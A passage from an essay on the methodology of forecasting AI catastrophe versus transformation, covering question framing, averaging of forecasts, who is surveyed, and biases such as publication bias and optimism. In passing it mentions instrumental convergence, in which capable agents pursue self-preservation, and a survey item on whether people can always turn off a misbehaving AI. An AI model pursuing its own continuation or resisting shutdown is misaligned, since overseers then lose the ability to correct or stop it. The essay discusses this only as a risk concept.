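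Suppose a forecaster gives "catastrophe" a support of 1 and "no catastrophe" a support of 19, so she answers 5%. She gives "transformation" 12 and "no transformation" 8, so she answers 60%, and her ratio of transformation to catastrophe is 12 to 1. The table shows what happens if listing the routes to an outcome doubles its support.

| Routes listed | Transformation | Catastrophe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
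| Neither | 60% | 5% | 12 to 1 |
| Disasters only | 60% | 9.5% | 6.3 to 1 |
| Transformations only | 75% | 5% | 15 to 1 |
| Both | 75% | 9.5% | 7.9 to 1 |

Existential risk research tends to resemble the second row, because researchers usually break disaster down by cause but often cover transformation with a single question about AGI or growth. A fairer questionnaire would also ask separately about AI, much longer lives, brain enhancement and settlement of other planets. But an equally detailed list does not restore the original ratio, as the last row shows, because doubling the support for a rare outcome nearly doubles its probability, while the probability of an outcome already at 60% can rise by a much smaller factor.

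The shorter list doesn't necessarily give the right answer. If the forecaster really had forgotten about pandemics, 9.5% may be the better estimate.

The tournament data allow a rough check on whether people inflated the risks from separate causes. Grilo reports mean annual extinction risks of 0.120% from AI, 0.021% from nuclear war and 0.008% from natural causes other than disease. These add up to about 0.149%, compared with 0.165% for extinction from all causes. If people had badly inflated the separate risks, the sum would probably be higher than the all-cause figure. But participants who saw all the questions could make their answers consistent, and the list of causes could also have raised the all-cause estimate.

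There is also some evidence of the opposite effect. In one series of experiments, people judged an outcome *less* likely after learning the probability of each route to it, apparently because each number looked small. This could affect how people read a table of extinction risks by cause. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed those experiments in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* and found that a small group of people who gave extremely low answers had produced much of the effect. The experiments are therefore only weak evidence that detailed lists would make most readers less worried.

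Nobody knows how strong either effect is for events as rare as extinction. *Analyizing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact* (2024) reviews experiments on a related mistake, judging two things happening together to be more likely than one of them alone. Almost none of its 416 data points are for events with a probability below 10%.

### Scales for quantities

Some forecasts of transformation concern a quantity, such as world output in 2100, and the scale shown to forecasters can affect their answers. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) reports that people's forecasts of an epidemic extended much further towards high values on a logarithmic scale than on an ordinary one. The effect was larger for more distant dates, because people were less certain and drew wider curves. A wide curve that looks balanced on a logarithmic scale gives a lot of probability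 to very large numbers.

The longest forecasts in that study covered about eight weeks. Over 75 years the effect would presumably be much larger, so a logarithmic scale for world output could raise the probability people give to explosive growth. Asking for odds, with examples of rare events, lowers their estimates of extinction. An organiser who used both formats in one survey could unintentionally get a very high ratio.

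### How averaging changes the ratio

A group's estimate depends on how the individual forecasts are combined. If five forecasters give extinction probabilities of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 40%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.2%.

A third method, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. This gives about 0.8%.

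Now suppose that the same people give transformation 30%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 85%.

| Method | Transformation | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 59% | 9.2% | 6.4 to 1 |
| Median | 60% | 1% | 60 to 1 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 61% | 0.8% | 75 to 1 |

The ratio changes almost twelvefold, and nearly all of the change comes from the forecasts of extinction. The highest forecast of extinction is 4,000 times the lowest, while the highest forecast of transformation is less than three times the lowest. Defining transformation as something rare, such as growth above 15% in a year, would probably spread out the forecasts of transformation too and make the ratio less predictable.

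#### The real spread of answers

The tournament participants disagreed even more than these five. Grilo converted each person's forecast for extinction between 2023 and 2100 into a constant annual risk and left out answers of exactly zero. The last column below shows his figures converted back to risks for the whole period.

| Extinction from any cause | Annual risk | By the end of 2100 at that rate |
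|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.0000127% | 0.001% |
| Geometric mean | 0.0136% | 1.1% |
| Median | 0.0287% | 2.2% |
| Mean | 0.165% | 12% |
| 95th percentile | 0.857% | 49% |

The 12% somewhat overstates the average forecast for the whole period, because averaging the annual risks before converting them gives more weight to a few very high ones. Someone who gives transformation a 60% chance would get a ratio of about 57 to 1 from the geometric mean, 27 to 1 from the median, and 5 to 1 or somewhat more from the mean.

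Grilo points out that whose forecast one believes matters far more than how one averages the forecasts. The mean is 12 times the geometric mean, but the 95th percentile is about 68,000 times the 5th. For extinction by AI, the 95th percentile is 489,000 times the 5th.

#### Answers of exactly zero

Five of the 157 extinction forecasts were exactly zero, all from superforecasters. Grilo considers zero unreasonable because nobody can be infinitely confident of survival, and supposes that these forecasters meant an astronomically low number.

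A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers are. Leaving out the zeros avoids this, but it removes some of the least worried people. In the example of five forecasters, suppose the first changes her answer from 0.01% to zero. Dropping her raises the geometric mean of odds from 0.8% to 2.4%, while replacing her zero with one in a billion lowers it to 0.08%. The ratio of transformation to extinction is about 25 to 1 if she is dropped and 745 to 1 if her zero is replaced. The mean and the median of all five answers hardly change.

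The zeros affect the geometric mean less in the tournament, because it had many more participants. Replacing each zero with the lowest nonzero answer, about 1 in 100 billion by 2100, would lower the geometric mean by roughly half.

#### Which average to use

The choice should depend on why the forecasters disagree. Suppose each of the five has a different theory of how dangerous the world is, and a reader thinks exactly one theory is right but has no idea which. Her probability of extinction should then be the mean, 9.2%. The 40% forecast contributes 8 of those 9.2 percentage points. She cannot dismiss it just because it is unusual, but she should ask whether that forecaster's theory really has a one in five chance of being right. If she gives it a 5% chance and divides the rest equally among the others, her probability of extinction falls to about 3.5%.

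The geometric mean of odds makes more sense when forecasters share a broad view of the problem but have different evidence or make random proportional errors, with one estimate ten times too high and another ten times too low. It also responds consistently to new evidence. If a discovery doubles every forecaster's odds of extinction, the pooled odds double, whereas the odds implied by the mean rise by only 57% in this example.

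In *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017) list a weighted version of this method among those that produce good forecasts from crowds. Success on ordinary tournament questions is weaker evidence that the method works for extinction, because it gives the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million as much weight as the difference between 0.1% and 50%. The odds experiment suggests that many people have no firm basis for choosing between such small numbers. If the lowest of the five forecasters had written 1 in 10 million, the pooled estimate would have fallen from 0.8% to 0.2%.

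The median is the safest choice for describing what a typical participant thinks, since neither a zero nor a careless 99% can move it far. It is less suited to deciding how much to spend on prevention, because it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are. If the two highest forecasters in the example both raised their answers to 99%, the median would still be 1%.

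## Who is asked, and which biases favour one outcome

The choice of respondents can change an estimate of the risk of catastrophe as much as the wording of the question can. The table gives the median answers of five groups to broadly similar questions.

| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Audience at a Harvard event, March 2026 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if its developers proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% |
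| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

If a forecaster gives transformation a 60% chance, it is 2.4 times as likely as catastrophe using the safety leaders' median estimate of catastrophe, and about 160 times as likely using the superforecasters' median.

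### People who chose the subject

The 59 safety leaders attended a summit on existential risk and allowed the organisers to publish their answers. Their mean was 34%, and their answers ranged from 5%, the same as the typical AI researcher's, to 95%. The question covered outcomes besides death. One respondent put extinction below 10%, and others thought permanent disempowerment need not be bad if human values still shaped the future.

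These leaders also expected transformation soon, with a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Someone who shares their view of the danger and gives such AI a 95% chance of arriving by 2100 has a ratio of roughly 4 to 1.

People who think AI poses little danger rarely make a career of preventing it, so AI safety researchers would give high estimates whether or not the danger is high. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 2% and the other 200 put it at 30%. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second go into AI safety, the field has 48 members. Their median estimate is 30%, compared with 2% for all 1,000 researchers, even though nobody has changed their estimate.

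Prominent sceptics are no more representative than safety leaders. Thorstad, who doubts the singularity hypothesis, once put the risk from AI by 2070 at 0.00002%, less than a millionth of the safety leaders' median.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who came to hear about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then discussed the argument with him for about 35 minutes, raising objections, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the survey both before and after.

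The mean answer rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look like 20 percentage points. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard a talk about the danger may have felt pressure to report a higher figure, even in an anonymous survey.

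The effect of selection is clearer in another of their questions, because other pollsters had asked it in the same words. Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2023, 70% of American voters had agreed, as had about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have shifted since then, but a talk with that title probably attracts people who already take the subject seriously.

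The safety leaders' 25% and the Harvard audience's 50% are not directly comparable with the AI researchers' 5%. AI Impacts invited every researcher who had published at certain venues, whatever they thought about the risk, although only 15% responded. The researchers considered only AI, while the safety leaders considered every cause. The Harvard audience had to assume that nobody would restrain AI companies, and chose from seven ranges, while the researchers could write any number. Both 2026 groups also answered more than two years after the researchers. The researchers' 5% is a median and their mean was 16%, so the Harvard audience's initial estimate was ten times theirs by the median but only about three times by the mean.

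Selecting people for their interest in advanced AI can raise the probabilities given to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people at conferences on artificial general intelligence gave these outcomes a combined 52%, while the most-cited AI authors gave them 28%. The conference group's median probability that superintelligence would follow within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence was 90%, compared with 50% for the most-cited authors.

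### Whether knowledge raises concern

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited, to test how concern about AI's existential risk relates to knowledge of it. The survey asked how familiar they were with ideas such as instrumental convergence, the tendency of capable agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of this idea.

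Respondents who knew less about AI safety tended to be less concerned. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than humans), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

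But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so concern could equally lead to knowledge. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship in which Field also took part, and they would know the vocabulary from their work. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was also only weakly correlated (−0.23) with the view that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that view.

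Field also asked respondents to read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance. A five-minute reading is a poor test of what years of study might do. The 2023 study offers a better test, because the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the subject and the group's estimate barely moved. At Harvard, too, familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates before the event. Grace and colleagues report that AI researchers who had thought more about the risks gave extremely bad outcomes a higher probability, but this could be because study raises concern or because concerned people study the risks more.

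On balance, this evidence suggests that concern leads people to the literature more than the literature creates concern. Field's data also make it harder to blame scepticism on ignorance, because the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning, and a sceptic could blame their concern on that.

The two camps overlap more than their labels suggest. In Field's survey, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

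### Disagreement within each group

A person's group is a poor guide to their estimate. In the 2022 tournament, the highest superforecaster estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between one in a thousand and near certainty. Their median of 3% is imprecise because there were so few of them and they disagreed so widely. Grace and colleagues cite a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10%, so another sample of similar experts could easily have produced a median of 1% or 8%.

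The gap between the groups also narrows for later dates. The AI experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for extinction by 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. Comparing only the 2100 figures therefore understates how much the groups disagree about the next few years.

### Which forecasts reach readers

Bostrom concedes that publication bias may explain the alarming estimates by Leslie, Rees, Posner and himself, because scholars who see a severe threat are more likely to write books about it. He replies that the researchers who have seriously examined the question seem to agree that the risk is serious. This reply is weak because worry also influences who examines the question.

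Surveys largely avoid publication bias by asking people who had no plans to publish a forecast. The typical AI researcher's estimate of 5% is well below the individual estimates of 17% or more, as expected from publication bias, but it is not close to zero. Because the estimates cover different events and periods, the gap is only a rough measure of the bias.

Publication can exaggerate forecasts of transformation in the same way. In an example from AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 mention it. The median published prediction is therefore in the 2020s, although the median of all ten beliefs is around 2050. AI Impacts estimates that effects like this shift public predictions earlier by less than a decade overall.

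There is little direct evidence that published forecasts differ from polled ones. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* relies on a single case, a 1973 poll by the AI researcher Donald Michie. In that poll, 26 of 63 experts expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years. Müller and Bostrom report that about half of those who answered Michie's question about machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

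People who expect the next century to resemble this one have little reason to write books about it. Publication bias therefore probably inflates both extremes relative to continuity, and it could favour either extreme over the other.

### Vivid stories and bad news

People tend to overestimate dangers they hear about often. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a study that compared people's errors about causes of death with selective reporting in two newspapers and found correlations of 0.85 and 0.89. If frequent stories about AI disasters have the same effect, they inflate estimates of catastrophe.

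Fiction could have the opposite effect on extinction. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, suggests that people find a future more plausible if it makes a good story. A film in which everyone suddenly dies would be dull, so people may consider sudden extinction less likely than a robot invasion that human heroes defeat. Correcting for this "good-story bias" would lower the estimated probability of the dramatic scenarios, but might raise the estimated total probability of existential catastrophe.

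People also underestimate disasters they have never experienced. Yudkowsky cites research showing that people refuse flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidised, and that managers on flood plains seem not to worry about losses larger than those from recent floods. Extinction has no precedent for humans, so the flood research suggests that people would underestimate it. But the newspaper research suggests that they would overestimate any route to extinction that gets a lot of coverage.

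Some evidence does come from long-range forecasts that failed. Bostrom recalls two environmental books, *Population Bomb* and *Limits to Growth*, which predicted widespread famine and a failing economy before the end of the twentieth century. *Limits to Growth* sold 30 million copies. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly considered it "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. An alarming forecast can therefore attract a large audience, or come from a brilliant and well-informed person, and still be wrong. But these cases are not a random sample, and anyone could draw up a similar list of failed promises about technology.

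### Hope and commercial interest

Unrealistic optimism would make a good transformation seem too likely and catastrophe too unlikely. Bostrom reports that about three-quarters of motorists consider themselves safer than the typical driver. In one survey, almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten people in their field.

A driver can believe that accidents mostly happen to other people, but human extinction would happen to everyone, so it is unclear whether the same optimism applies. The evidence on personal risks is also mixed, since one study found that people overestimated many common threats to their own health. Bostrom warns that even if the evidence of bias about personal risks were firm, researchers would need to be careful in applying it to existential risks.

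AI developers have a more specific reason to expect a good transformation, because their income and reputation depend on it. In Field's survey, people in industry agreed most strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for academics and 1.6 for safety researchers. This fits a commercial bias, but the survey included only about 18 people from industry, and the difference from academics is small. In LEAP, AI company employees and economists gave similar forecasts, which makes a very large bias less likely.

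The heads of three leading AI companies have publicly mentioned risks of about 10–25%, well above the typical AI researcher's 5%. They would be unlikely to choose such figures if they wanted only to reassure people. Commercial interest does not always push estimates of catastrophe down, because warning that a product could threaten humanity also advertises its power.

Money could also influence people who study catastrophe. *Democratising Risk* notes that philanthropists have given existential-risk institutions hundreds of millions of dollars, and asks how researchers can keep their own assumptions out of their risk analyses. Researchers who concluded that the danger was negligible might find it harder to get funding. As with the companies, a motive alone does not show how far anyone's estimate is wrong.

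### Attachment to the present

People who expect the world to stay much as it is will underestimate both transformation and catastrophe. Bostrom cites the economist Robert Heilbroner, who argued that for all of prehistory and most of recorded history, people expected material conditions to remain the same. That expectation was sensible when technology changed too slowly for anyone to notice, but it becomes a bias if people keep it after change has sped up.

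Forecasts about AI provide more direct evidence. Kestin and Soares note that AI could win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021. Grace and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers moved the dates by which they expected AI to do 32 tasks, making 21 earlier and 11 later. The average date moved one year earlier, so by their own later judgement, the researchers' 2022 dates had been slightly too late.

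Superforecasters may be especially likely to favour the status quo. On questions about the next year or two, "no change" is often the right answer, so forecasters who prefer it can build excellent records. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* points out that nobody has evaluated superforecasters over periods as long as those in the tournament. But this preference is not always a mistake, as superforecasters did better than the experts on hydrogen and carbon capture, where progress was slow.

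Some people may also dismiss an idea because it sounds like science fiction. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one of Field's respondents named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Bostrom's good-story bias would make such a scenario seem more plausible, but its resemblance to films seems to have made it less plausible to this respondent. Yudkowsky writes that human extinction seems to trigger a "different mode of thinking", in which people who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive, but his example is about how much people care rather than how likely they think extinction is.

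Correcting for attachment to the present would usually lower the ratio of transformation to catastrophe, because the rarer outcome has more room to rise.

### From a bias to a correction

The evidence that people underestimated AI comes from forecasts of the technology itself, some made years ahead. The evidence for unrealistic optimism comes mainly from studies of driving and careers, and the evidence about bad news from judgements of common causes of death. Nobody has shown that these effects appear in forecasts about the next century, let alone that they are equally strong there.

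Identifying a bias in long-range forecasts does not provide a reliable way to correct for it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to become AI researchers, so experts' dates for human-level AI are probably too early. People working on artificial general intelligence gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, who gave dates several decades earlier than outsiders. AI Impacts treats these gaps as a rough upper limit on the bias, but accepts that greater expertise could explain them.

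If someone in 2013 had taken the median date of 2040 from the general-intelligence conferences in Müller and Bostrom's survey and added 20 years to correct for selection, the resulting date of 2060 would now look much worse than the original. The selection effect may have been real, but experts were also underestimating progress, and that error seems to have been larger.

The newspaper study cannot provide a correction either, because a correlation of 0.85 measures how closely people's errors follow the coverage, not how large the errors are. If every error were ten times as large, the correlation would still be 0.85.

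A forecaster who starts with 60% for transformation and 5% for catastrophe has a ratio of 12 to 1. The corrected ratio is 24 to 1 if publication bias doubled her figure for catastrophe, and 6 to 1 if optimism halved it. If she doesn't know which effect is stronger, she has better grounds for reporting the whole range than for choosing either correction.
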